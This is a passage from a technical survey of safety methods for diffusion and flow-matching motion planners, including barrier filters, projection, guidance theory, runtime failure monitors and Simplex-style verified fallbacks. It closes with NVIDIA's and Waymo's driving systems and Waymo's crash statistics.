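With the steering fixed, the barrier's rate of change is the car's speed multiplied by a number that depends on the car's position and direction. A speed of zero makes the rate zero, so Ku and Lyu can prove that an allowed speed always exists. But the formula has no term for the motion of other vehicles. If the car is stationary and another car is approaching it at 10 m/s, the formula still gives a rate of zero, although the gap is shrinking. The program uses the other vehicles' predicted positions at every step, but the proof is valid only if those vehicles are stationary.

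The rule for choosing the speed also does not limit braking. In the experiments, the program allowed violations of the barrier condition when necessary, with a penalty, and these were needed less often as denoising progressed.

The tests used nuPlan, a benchmark that combines recorded city driving with simulated traffic. Ku and Lyu selected all 68 scenarios, about 7% of one test set, in which their base planner, DiffusionPlanner, collides, so its collision rate on them is 100%. PC-Diffuser reduced the rate to 10.29%, or seven scenarios. Guidance by a distance penalty left it at 74%, and the three versions of SafeDiffuser left it at 79% to 89%. These comparison figures fit counts out of 70 better than counts out of 68, so the other methods may not have been tested on exactly the same scenarios, but that could not explain so large a difference.

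Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to the simulator, where other cars sometimes close in on the vehicle from all directions and make a crash unavoidable. They also describe their method as reactive, with little ability to anticipate how human drivers will respond. The missing term for other vehicles' motion may also contribute to the collisions.

The correction raised the composite driving score on the full test set from 0.83 to 0.88. An at-fault collision halves this score or sets it to zero. Correcting the plan only once, at the final denoising step, gave a collision rate of 16.91% on the hard scenarios. Correcting it at every step takes five times as long as running the base planner and allows only two plans per second.

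### Sampling in step with the robot

*Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) removes the difference between denoising time and real time. Its generator, SafeStreamingFlow, learns a velocity field that leads from the robot's current state towards the goal, instead of turning noise into a whole plan. Each flow step gives the state the robot should reach next. A simple controller turns that state into a command, and a barrier filter corrects the command just before the robot executes it.

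These commands are accelerations, so each one changes the robot's speed at the next step and its position only one step later. The filter therefore needs a second condition, which limits how fast the margin in the wall rule may shrink. With a gain of 1 per second, the rule is $v \le d$ and the margin is $d - v$.

Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the margin may shrink by at most half per step. A robot 0.5 m from the wall, moving at 0.4 m/s, has a margin of 0.1. At the next step it will be 0.46 m away and must keep a margin of at least 0.05, so it may speed up to 0.41 m/s. If it were already moving at 0.5 m/s, its margin would be zero and it would have to slow to 0.45 m/s, which means braking at 0.5 m/s². If the robot could not brake that hard, the filter would have no solution.

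Jang and colleagues have not proved that their filter always has a solution. In the largest maze, the filter sometimes found none, and the robot broke the constraint in a few runs. Execution was still much safer than with earlier methods. The hopping robot never broke its height limit in 100 runs, though its score was lower with the filter (51.4) than without it (57.4). Each action took about 7 milliseconds to compute, compared with about one second for SafeDiffuser.

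In a simulated warehouse, the robot broke the constraint in 1% of runs with SafeStreamingFlow, 11% with SafeFlowMatcher and 19% with SafeDiffuser. The one violation with SafeStreamingFlow happened after the planned period ended. With two classical planners, RRT* and A*, the robot never broke the constraint. It safely reached the goal in 51% of runs with SafeStreamingFlow, compared with 41% for A* and 56% for RRT*.

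Feedback from the robot's measured state accounts for part of this. When the robot instead followed a full sequence of states computed in advance, violations in the warehouse rose to 7%. On one racetrack, where the team tested only this method, the car broke the constraint in 20% of runs even though every plan satisfied it. All the experiments were in simulation.

### Choosing another route

A filter that makes small corrections works badly when an obstacle blocks a whole route. For example, if a trolley blocks the left-hand route, the filter pushes the waypoints to the edge of the trolley, and the plan may stop there. Going right would be better, and the generator can already produce that route.

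*Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) trains a generator with up to four extra input numbers that control which route the plan takes. Similar values give similar plans. When a new obstacle appears, the program first adjusts these numbers to increase the plan's smallest clearance. It then corrects individual waypoints, much as SafeFlowMatcher does.

Tests of Latent Barrier Steering covered three tasks with three obstacle layouts each. SafeDiffuser, SafeFlowMatcher and a similar filter called SafeFlow kept at least 98% of plans safe, but their plans reached the goal in only 0% to 53% of cases. With Latent Barrier Steering, every plan was safe and 82% to 100% reached the goal. Generating 64 plans and correcting the one with the most clearance produced plans that reached the goal at most 36% of the time, probably because the plans with the most clearance often did not go there.

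Zhang and colleagues prove that the first stage finds a safe plan in finite time if a small change to the input numbers can always improve an unsafe plan. This can't be true everywhere if a single number controls whether the robot goes left or right. Plans between the two routes hit the post, so the clearance has a lowest point there, where small changes make no difference. A search that starts to the left of this point goes to the left route, even if the trolley is there. In the tests, the first stage usually ended before the plan had the required margin, and the waypoint correction provided the remainder.

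The first stage takes 0.35 to 4.5 seconds, which is too slow for frequent replanning. The guarantee covers only the planned waypoints. For the robot arm, these describe the path of its hand, so the elbow could still hit something.

### Projection onto the allowed plans

Instead of limiting how fast a plan approaches an obstacle, a program can move the plan directly to the nearest allowed one. Christopher and colleagues proposed this for diffusion models in 2024, with a projection after each denoising step:

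$$P_C(x) = \arg\min_{y \in C} \|y - x\|^2$$

where $C$ is the set of plans that satisfy all the constraints.

The guarantees from projecting onto $C$ depend on whether $C$ is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If it is, exactly one plan in $C$ is nearest to the plan being projected, and standard solvers reliably find it. Projection then never moves two plans further apart. If the last operation is a projection, the final plan satisfies the constraints whatever the network outputs. Limits on joint angles and on the distance between successive waypoints are convex.

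Avoiding a post is not a convex constraint, because the average of a plan that passes on the left and one that passes on the right goes through the post. A plan exactly midway between the two sides is equally close to an allowed plan on each side, so a tiny change can switch which one the projection picks. If two neighbouring waypoints lie 2 cm to either side of the post's centre, projecting each separately sends them to opposite edges of the post, as in a local trap. A speed limit would rule out that jump, but the solver must then move part of the plan round the post, and it may get stuck on a plan that still breaks a constraint. The developer can make the problem convex by choosing a side in advance, but the planner can then no longer use the other route.

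*Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (2026) compares these methods on an obstacle-avoidance benchmark with constraints that were absent from training. Projected diffusion was safe in 45% of runs and completed the task in 79%. Gradient guidance was safe in 24% of runs and the time-varying version of SafeDiffuser in only 2%, although both completed the task in at least 95%.

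Later methods account for how the robot moves when they correct the trajectory. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) refine the trajectory at every denoising step with a model-predictive controller, which optimises a sequence of commands using a model of the robot. They warn that such a controller can fail to find a safe solution when the diffusion model gives it a poor starting point, so they first steer the denoising with barrier functions. They tested the method in simulation and on a physical arm.

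*Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2026) proves that, for this kind of method, the next state is safe if the current state is safe and the command satisfies a slightly tightened barrier condition. The proof does not hold if the linear approximation of the barrier is too inaccurate or if no command satisfies the condition. In the latter case, the program increases the clearance and tries again.

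*DiRecT* (2026) drops the constraints on intermediate plans and enforces them only on the final clean trajectory. In the obstacle-avoidance comparison, most of its remaining failures occurred while the robot was following the plan.

### Why guidance by a reward guarantees nothing

Guidance by a score makes collisions rarer, but with a finite penalty even perfect guidance does not rule them out. In the single-number calculation with four flow steps, about 4% of plans hit the post. A penalty of 3 makes each of these plans $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, times as likely relative to the others, which reduces the collision rate to 0.2%. In practice, guidance is also imperfect because the program estimates the score of a finished plan from a noisy one.

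A result from probability theory, Doob's h-transform, describes the guidance that would exclude bad plans entirely. Let $S$ be the set of allowed plans, and define

$$h(x,t) = \Pr\big[\,x_0 \in S \ \big|\ x_t = x\,\big]$$

Let $h(x)$ be the probability that ordinary sampling, continued from the noisy plan $x$, will end in an allowed plan. The ideal guidance adds a term proportional to $\nabla \log h(x)$ at every step. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026) derives the resulting process. The starting noise must also be drawn from an adjusted distribution.

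The push becomes stronger as the remaining noise decreases. If a waypoint is exactly on the edge of a wall's forbidden zone and the rest of sampling only adds normal noise with standard deviation $s$, then $\nabla \log h$ is about $0.8/s$. This is 1.6 per metre when $s$ is 0.5 m and 16 per metre when $s$ is 5 cm. A fixed penalty does not grow this way, so noise can still carry the waypoint over the edge near the end of sampling.

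The ideal h-transform process produces allowed plans with the same relative probabilities as the original generator. Sampling from the original generator and discarding disallowed plans gives exactly the same distribution. If 4% of plans collide, this takes 1.04 draws per accepted plan on average. The h-transform would be more useful when allowed plans are rare, as in the obstacle task of Giacomarra and colleagues, where each success took about 11 draws.

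$h$ is hard to compute because it depends on every way that sampling could continue. *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in motif scaffolding* (2023), a paper on protein design, explains that common guidance methods approximate $h$ and so lose the guarantee. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) shows how to train a network to estimate $h$ from finished samples marked only as pass or fail. At high noise, however, $h$ is nearly the same for every sample, so it gives little information about which way to push.

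The h-transform also requires a sampler that adds noise as it runs. With DDIM or standard flow matching, the starting noise determines the plan, so $h$ is either 0 or 1 and the gradient of its logarithm gives no useful direction. *h-Flow* (2026), a paper on image editing, notes that the transform is undefined for such samplers. With them, one can choose only the starting noise, as certified guidance does.

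*Training-Free Guided Diffusion for Planning* (ICML 2026) analyses the difference between ideal and approximate guidance, and gives explicit error bounds and probabilistic guarantees that a plan will satisfy its constraints. It also treats the choice of guidance as a control problem that needs no further training. The experiments apply this approach to robot navigation, including tasks with natural-language instructions.

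A bound on the guidance error can be converted into a bound on the probability of a forbidden plan. The ideal sampler never produces a forbidden plan, so an approximate sampler within a total variation distance of 0.01 of it produces one at most 1% of the time. For samplers that add noise at every step, a standard inequality bounds this distance by a constant times the typical size of the guidance error. Lowering the guaranteed violation rate from 10% to 1% therefore requires guidance that is ten times as accurate. This accuracy may be hardest to achieve near the edge of an obstacle at the end of sampling, where the ideal guidance grows without limit.

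Other probability bounds depend on simpler assumptions about the generator. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) joins short segments between points on a safe route and proves that shorter segments make large deviations less likely. The proof treats the errors in different segments as independent and approximates them by a standard random process, but a trained network's errors may not behave that way.

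### What each method certifies

The violation rates below come from different tests, so only rates from the same test are comparable. "Driving" means the scenarios in which the base planner crashes, and "avoidance" means the obstacle-avoidance benchmark.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Robot dynamics assumed | Obstacle information needed | Measured violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward guidance | Nothing | None | A penalty with a gradient | Driving 74%, avoidance 76% |
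| Projected diffusion | Final waypoints, if the projection succeeds | Only what the constraints include | Formulas for the allowed set | Avoidance 55% |
| SafeDiffuser | Final waypoints | None | A differentiable barrier | Driving 79–89%, avoidance 98%, hopper 85%, warehouse 19% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | Final waypoints | None | A differentiable barrier | Hopper 99%, warehouse 11% |
| PC-Diffuser | Simulated drive along the plan, with other vehicles still | Bicycle model | Positions and predicted paths of other vehicles | Driving 10% |
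| SafeStreamingFlow | Modelled motion at each time step, while the filter has a solution | Known equations of motion | Barriers, quadratic in the tests | Hopper 0%, warehouse 1% |
| Latent Barrier Steering | Final waypoints | None | A differentiable barrier | None in the plans |

All the methods in the table require the obstacles' positions. In most of the experiments, the researchers wrote these positions into the barrier functions, but a deployed robot would have to get them from its sensors. An altered camera image could therefore put the barrier in the wrong place.

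## Monitors that detect failure at run time, and verified fallbacks

Constraints on obstacles do not prevent failures that nobody specified, such as a gripper closing on air or a robot stalling halfway through a task. A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks the policy's behavior as it runs and raises an alarm when a failure appears to be occurring or likely. It needs no formula for the failure, but it can miss failures and raise false alarms. An alarm helps only if the robot has a safe action to take next.

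### Why spread is a poor warning sign

A generator with several modes can produce widely different plans for the same observation even when the network is confident. A simple monitor that draws several plans and treats a wide spread as a sign of uncertainty can therefore raise false alarms.

Suppose a working generator sends half of its plans 1 m to the left of the post and half 1 m to the right, all to within a few centimetres. The variance of the sideways offset is about 1 m². A faulty generator spreads its plans evenly between 1.125 m left and 1.125 m right, and 44% of them hit the post. Its variance is only 0.42 m², so an alarm triggered by high variance would stop the working generator and pass the faulty one.

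*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) instead uses entropy, which measures how many different outcomes the plans are spread over. If we sort the offsets into nine 25 cm bins, the healthy plans fill two bins and have an entropy of 1 bit, while the confused plans fill all nine and have an entropy of 3.2 bits.

Monitors can also flag unfamiliar camera images, but a policy can often cope with them. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested three monitors that compare images with those from earlier successful runs. On a simulated box-closing task with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, all three raised a false alarm on every successful run.

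### Sentinel

Agia and colleagues' own monitor, Sentinel, was an early one designed for diffusion policies. It relies on the fact that a robot that replans before finishing a plan predicts some future moments twice. At each replanning, Sentinel draws a batch of plans and compares their distribution over the shared moments with that of the previous batch. It adds up the differences during the run:

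$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} D(\text{old plans}_i,\ \text{new plans}_i)$$

Sentinel raises an alarm when this sum passes a threshold. It compares distributions, so one sampled plan going left and the next going right doesn't by itself trigger an alarm. But if half of the plans go each way every time the robot replans, the distance is close to zero even when the robot keeps switching sides. And when the robot commits to the left and the right-hand plans disappear, the distance is large although nothing is wrong.

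A policy can also fail consistently, for instance by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel gives GPT-4o, a vision-language model, a video of the run so far, the task description and the elapsed time, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so this check suits failures that are not urgent.

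On a real robot that pushes a chair, the consistency test detected eight of ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successful runs. The vision-language model detected nine failures with no false alarms. Together they detected all ten after an average of 9.6 seconds, with one false alarm. In simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, the consistency test alone detected 44% of failures and the combination detected 93%.

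The consistency check did worse in later tests. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, found that it usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have ended. It also took 1.45 seconds per step to draw 256 plans.

Römer and colleagues tested this monitor on block-pushing data from the Sentinel study and measured a balanced accuracy of 71%, whereas Agia and colleagues had reported over 90%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so random guessing scores 50%. The two teams set their thresholds differently, which may explain some of the gap. Römer and colleagues also found that a running total mostly picks out failed runs because they last longer.

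### Later detectors

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its best-performing version uses a flow-matching network that should map familiar observations to standard normal noise and unfamiliar ones to longer vectors. The score is the vector's squared length. In three of the simulated tasks, an observation has 274 numbers, so the squared length of standard normal noise averages 274, with a standard deviation of about 23, and a score of 400 would stand out. Computing the score takes about 0.04 seconds.

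The team tested several such scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a sudden 10 cm camera shift, and on two real tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer has to choose a score before seeing the results. The best alarms came, on average, before a successful run would have ended.

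FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if both the unfamiliarity of the observations and the entropy among the sampled plans stay high over a short window. It needs 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Across three simulated and two real tasks, it caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. Its alarms came, on average, 30% of the way to the time limit. When either signal alone could trigger the alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. The team chose the window length and threshold type that worked best on these tasks, so results on a new task may be worse.

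*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for large robot models that perform many tasks. A small network computes a failure score from the robot model's internal features in less than a millisecond. The detector learns from successful and failed runs and is meant to work on tasks it wasn't trained on.

The study measures how often a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, with 50% meaning chance. The best version averaged 78% on unfamiliar simulated tasks. On unfamiliar tasks with a real arm, no detector exceeded 64%, even though the team had collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. Simulated failures often run until the time limit, so a detector could identify them by run length alone. To prevent this, the team cut all runs of a task to the same length before scoring them.

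Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, avoid drawing extra plans by measuring how much the denoising path bends. If a flow-matching generator has only one possible answer, the path from noise to plan is straight. Their score adds up the changes in velocity $v$ between successive flow steps and divides by the average speed:

$$\text{accel} = \frac{\sum_t \|v_t - v_{t-1}\|}{\text{average of } \|v_t\|}$$

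They report that it matches or beats detectors that need extra samples or training. However, the score responds to any choice between routes. In the single-number calculation for the post with four flow steps, the start at 0.5 leads safely to the left and scores 3.1, while the start at 0.02 leads into the post and scores 3.8. With only one possible route, the score would be zero. The score therefore clearly shows that there are two routes but only weakly separates the safe plan from the collision.

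*Looking Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called temporal verification. A small network scores four candidate plans by how well they continue the robot's recent motion, and the robot follows the best one. The method does not prove that a plan is safe or raise an alarm. The network is trained by contrasting demonstrated actions with actions from other moments of the same run and with plans made using too few flow steps.

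This raised success from 73.2% to 79.8% on one simulated benchmark and from 72.3% to 81.3% on another. The network picked one of the two candidates closest to the demonstrator's action in just over 70% of cases, compared with 50% for a random choice. If all four candidates are bad, the robot still executes one of them. The study does not report a detection rate, false-alarm rate or warning times.

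| Method | Data needed | Main result | Timing of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Successful runs | Chair pushing: caught 10 of 10 failures, flagged 1 of 10 good runs | After 9.6 s on average |
| FAIL-Detect | Successful runs | Best balanced accuracy about 76% in simulation, 74% on a robot | Before a successful run would end |
| SAFE | Successful and failed runs | Ranks failures correctly 78% of the time on unfamiliar simulated tasks, at most 64% on real ones | After the failure in the real examples shown |
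| FIPER | Successful runs | Caught 91% of failures, flagged 35% of good runs | 30% of the time limit |
| Temporal verification | Demonstrations | Raised task success by 6.6 and 9 percentage points | No alarm |

Early alarms are useful only if the detector rarely flags successful runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector that flags every run immediately is useless despite its excellent detection time.

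### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Most of these monitors set their thresholds with conformal prediction, using the highest score from each of a set of successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and a false-alarm limit of 5%. The threshold is then the largest of the 19 scores, because a new successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding them all. With ten calibration runs, as in the chair-pushing test, the same method can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%.

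The guarantee only limits false alarms during successful runs, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure. Agia and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and that getting one would require data from failed runs.

Suppose 50 of a robot's next 1,000 runs will fail, and a detector catches 80% of failures but wrongly stops 5% of good runs. It catches 40 failures and misses 10. It also stops about 48 of the 950 good runs, so fewer than half of its alarms are real. If the policy improves until only five runs in 1,000 fail, the detector catches four of them and still stops about 50 good runs. Operators who see about 12 false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them.

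At FIPER's headline rates, the monitor would miss four or five of 50 failures and stop about 330 good runs. FIPER's own false-alarm theorem does not cover the type of threshold behind those rates. With a type that the theorem covers, the monitor caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of good runs. At those rates, it would miss 14 of the 50 failures and stop about 150 good runs. Even this false-alarm rate is above the limits of 1% to 10% that the team set. A likely reason is that the tests included altered scenes, which the theorem excludes.

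The guarantee often weakens when conditions change. Xu and colleagues found that thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes flagged almost every run on the real robot after they crumpled the towel or changed its colour. In *SAFE*, the share of successful runs that raised no alarm fell below the intended level on three of five benchmarks. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour as other possible causes.

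Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, calibrate on failed runs too. Their method looks for a threshold $h$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\text{false alarms}(h) \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \text{early detections}(h) \ge \beta\big] \ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

where an early detection is an alarm no later than the moment at which a person judged that the run had gone wrong. Both targets held every time the procedure certified a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of the time for other detectors. On tasks outside the calibration data, where the theorem does not apply, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of cases.

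A guarantee on a detector's miss rate becomes harder to obtain as the policy improves, because failures become rarer. By the same calculation as for collision-free runs, showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 5% of failures requires at least 59 failed runs, all of them caught. Collecting that many takes about 1,180 runs if 5% of runs fail, and about 11,800 if 0.5% fail.

### An untrusted planner with a trusted backup

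The Simplex architecture is a long-established way to pair a switching decision with a safe response. Engineers developed it to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller that nobody has verified, such as a diffusion planner.
- A simple fallback controller, verified in advance, that keeps the system safe but may perform poorly.
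- A decision module that chooses which of the two controls the system.

The decision module switches to the fallback when the main controller's action might be unsafe. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module returns control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable again. This approach is more generally called *runtime assurance*. *GURU* (2026) traces the architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha and lists later uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

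Because the safety argument covers only the checker and the fallback, a developer can retrain the generator without repeating the proof. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation the main promise of the architecture, but warns that a common way of certifying such systems violates the conditions it depends on. The separation fails if the planner and the checker share a mistake. For example, if both get the post's position from the same altered camera image, the checker will approve a plan that hits the real post. A separate sensor, such as the laser scanner on Yin and colleagues' corridor robot, avoids this problem.

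A learned alarm can trigger the fallback, but the fallback then won't start when the alarm misses a failure. The alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to work. A robot that needs half a metre to stop cannot stop in time if the warning comes 20 cm before the obstacle. A safety proof therefore requires the decision module to check that the fallback will still work after the next action, even when nothing seems wrong.

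### Always keeping a way to stop

Suppose that the robot replans once a second. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It takes the first second of the new plan and computes every state the robot could be in by the end of it.
2. It looks for a fallback that brings the robot from any of these states to a safe stop.
3. If that first second is safe and such a fallback exists, the robot carries out the first second and stores the fallback.
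4. Otherwise, the robot follows the fallback it stored in the previous round.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest in a safe place, so standing still is its first fallback. Suppose it has a verified fallback at the start of a round. If the checker accepts the new plan, the robot is safe for the next second and then has a new verified fallback. If the checker rejects the plan, the robot follows the old fallback, whose remaining part is still safe. In both cases, the robot ends the round safe and with a verified fallback, so it stays safe indefinitely.

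Suppose the robot is 2 m from the post's centre and moving towards it at 1 m/s. It can brake at 1 m/s², so it stops within 0.5 m, and its tracking error is at most 0.1 m. If a new plan continues straight ahead, the robot could be as close as 0.9 m to the post's centre after a second and 0.4 m after braking. The rule requires at least 0.5 m, so the checker rejects the plan. The robot brakes at once and stops at least 1.4 m from the centre. It can then draw a new plan, which may go left or right.

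A plan that ends inside the post can pass the checker as long as its first second leaves the robot able to stop. If the computation takes too long, the program rejects the plan, so a slow computer makes the robot stop more often but does not make it less safe. The safety argument holds for every noise draw because it doesn't depend on the generator producing a good plan.

The proof still depends on a correct braking model, a limit on disturbances, and reliable positions for the robot and the obstacles. Kim and colleagues' parking system has the same structure, but the induction does not apply to it because its safety margins hold only with a stated probability.

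### Fail-safe trajectories in traffic

*Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applies the induction to city driving, where obstacles move. The program computes a reachable set for each other road user, which contains every position that user could occupy at each moment while obeying the traffic rules and the limits of physics. It then looks for a *fail-safe trajectory*, which branches off from the intended path and leads to a safe state, such as standing still where stopping is allowed. The vehicle follows the intended path only if both the part before the branch and the fail-safe trajectory avoid all the reachable sets. The team tested the method on critical city situations recorded in real traffic.

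The sets grow quickly with time. If a pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, the set is a circle with a radius of 2 m after one second and 6 m after three. A car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) that brakes at 7 m/s² takes two seconds to stop, so its fail-safe trajectory must avoid a circle that grows to a radius of 4 m. The sets are smaller if the program assumes that people follow traffic rules. If it assumes that pedestrians stay on the pavement when cars have priority, the car can drive past them, but the proof no longer covers someone who steps into the road. The program can stop assuming that a person will follow a rule once they break it, but by then the car may be too close to stop.

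The guarantee is therefore that the vehicle will not cause an accident if others follow the assumed rules. Another driver can still hit it from behind while it is stopped. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect every relevant road user, or that the program accounts for someone emerging from any hidden area.

According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), run-time monitors check for collisions, road boundaries and a feasible fallback, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. For example, a vehicle that turns safely into a restricted area may have no permitted way to continue. The paper adds checks on whether a command leaves enough of the mission's budget to reach all the required points.

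### When stopping is not safe

A fallback must end in a state that the system can maintain. For a wheeled robot on a flat floor, standing still is enough. An arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil may be safe only until someone walks into it, and a surgical robot may do harm by stopping with a needle in tissue. A legged robot falls if it stops mid-stride, so its fallback might have to finish the step and reach a stable stance. Verifying this requires a proof about contact forces. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, so its fallback must include a landing place.

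On a motorway, a stationary car is a hazard. A car at 30 m/s can brake to a stop in under four seconds, but changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder might take ten. If another driver can accelerate at 2 m/s², after ten seconds that driver could be up to 100 m further ahead than at constant speed. Reachable sets of that size may cover every gap the car could use.

A fallback can instead end in a steady motion that a simple controller can maintain, such as following the car ahead at a sufficient distance. Suppose both cars travel at speed $v$, the following car starts braking after a delay $t_r$, and the braking rates are $b$ for the following car and $b_{\text{lead}}$ for the car ahead. If the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the one behind, the required gap is

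$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}$$

At 30 m/s with a half-second delay, the required gap is 15 m if both cars can brake equally hard. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the one behind at only 6 m/s², the required gap is about 34 m. This controller avoids stopping in the traffic lane, but it also needs a safe response when the car ahead leaves the road or another car cuts in.

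### How often the checker overrides the planner

The override rate depends on how the planner drives as well as on how often it makes mistakes. Suppose the planner in the motorway example learned from people who follow at 25 m. A checker that requires 15 m accepts its normal driving, but one that requires 34 m rejects it continually. The fallback then does most of the driving, so the learned planner's test results are of little use for predicting how the car will behave. Repeated hard braking could also endanger the cars behind, even though each stop satisfies the proof.

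If rejections come from unlucky noise draws, the generator can sample again. If the checker rejects 40% of plans independently, a batch of five plans will all fail about 1% of the time. When that happens, the robot follows its fallback for one round, which may mean only a brief slowdown before the next plan passes. More draws do not help when every plan has the same fault, such as following too closely.

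In the parking tests of Kim and colleagues, the checker raised the success rate, so a checker does not always make a robot less capable. Unnecessary switches can still be a problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce these switches. A developer can also train the generator on demonstrations that keep the distances the checker requires. This would reduce overrides without weakening the proof, although the robot might then drive more slowly or leave larger gaps than people do.

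## What developers and regulators accept for deployed vehicles and robots

NVIDIA and Waymo both put a second system between a generative planner and the vehicle's controls. Their designs resemble the Simplex architecture, but neither company's description includes a proof that the vehicle always has a safe fallback. Both support their safety claims mainly with testing and structured arguments, and Waymo also publishes crash statistics. The main standards accept this kind of evidence.

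### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) attaches a diffusion decoder with 2.3 billion parameters to a much larger model that interprets the camera images. In NVIDIA's test with seven cameras and ten denoising steps, it used about 76 GB of memory, more than the 64 GB in NVIDIA's in-car computer. The smaller models intended for cars are different networks, so test results and proofs for the original would not apply to them.

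In *LLM Info* (August 2026), NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with such models around late 2026 or early 2027. In January, TechInformed (2026) had reported that a Mercedes-Benz running Alpamayo would launch in the United States by the end of March. Either that launch slipped or the car's first software used a different network. *Alpamayo-R1* reports road tests in a city, so a flow-matching planner has at least run in a real car.

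According to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end AI system, which turns sensor data into driving decisions, in parallel with a conventional safety system. Kani does not say whether the AI system uses diffusion. In a diagram from NVIDIA (2025), safety guardrails receive the AI system's plan, and the controls receive either a validated version of it or a fallback plan.

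NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to the simpler system when confidence is low. Like a learned alarm, this switch won't help if the planner is confidently wrong. NVIDIA does not say whether the evaluator also checks, before every action, that the fallback could still take over, as a Simplex-style proof requires. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" without describing them. In June 2026, NVIDIA gave more detail about one layer, which consists of deterministic, rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking. Engineers can analyse such rules far more easily than a large network.

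NVIDIA sells a similar system for robots. According to NVIDIA, safety monitoring runs on the same computer as the AI, and cameras around the worksite add to what the robot sees. Those cameras could detect an obstacle that the robot's own camera has missed or located incorrectly.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces trajectories and a separate layer in the car that verifies them. Waymo does not say in that publication whether the model uses diffusion, flow matching or another method, so it is unclear how much of the research on diffusion planners applies to it.

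Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. But the layer also uses AI, including techniques such as reinforcement learning. Waymo describes no proof of the kind the Simplex architecture relies on, and does not explain what the car does when the layer rejects a trajectory.

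The planner and the validation layer may also share mistakes, because in the 2025 description the same decoder generates the trajectories and supplies signals for validating them. Waymo's combination of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) makes a shared mistake less likely than cameras alone would.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. It does not say whether those networks use diffusion or what checks their commands go through.

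### The road record

Waymo has published crash rates for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. It compares them with human drivers' crash rates in the same areas, based on police records, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The figures include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
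|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The unrounded figures imply three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine over the same distance, still far below 58. Evidence from single cities can be much weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles and reports a reduction of 100%. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

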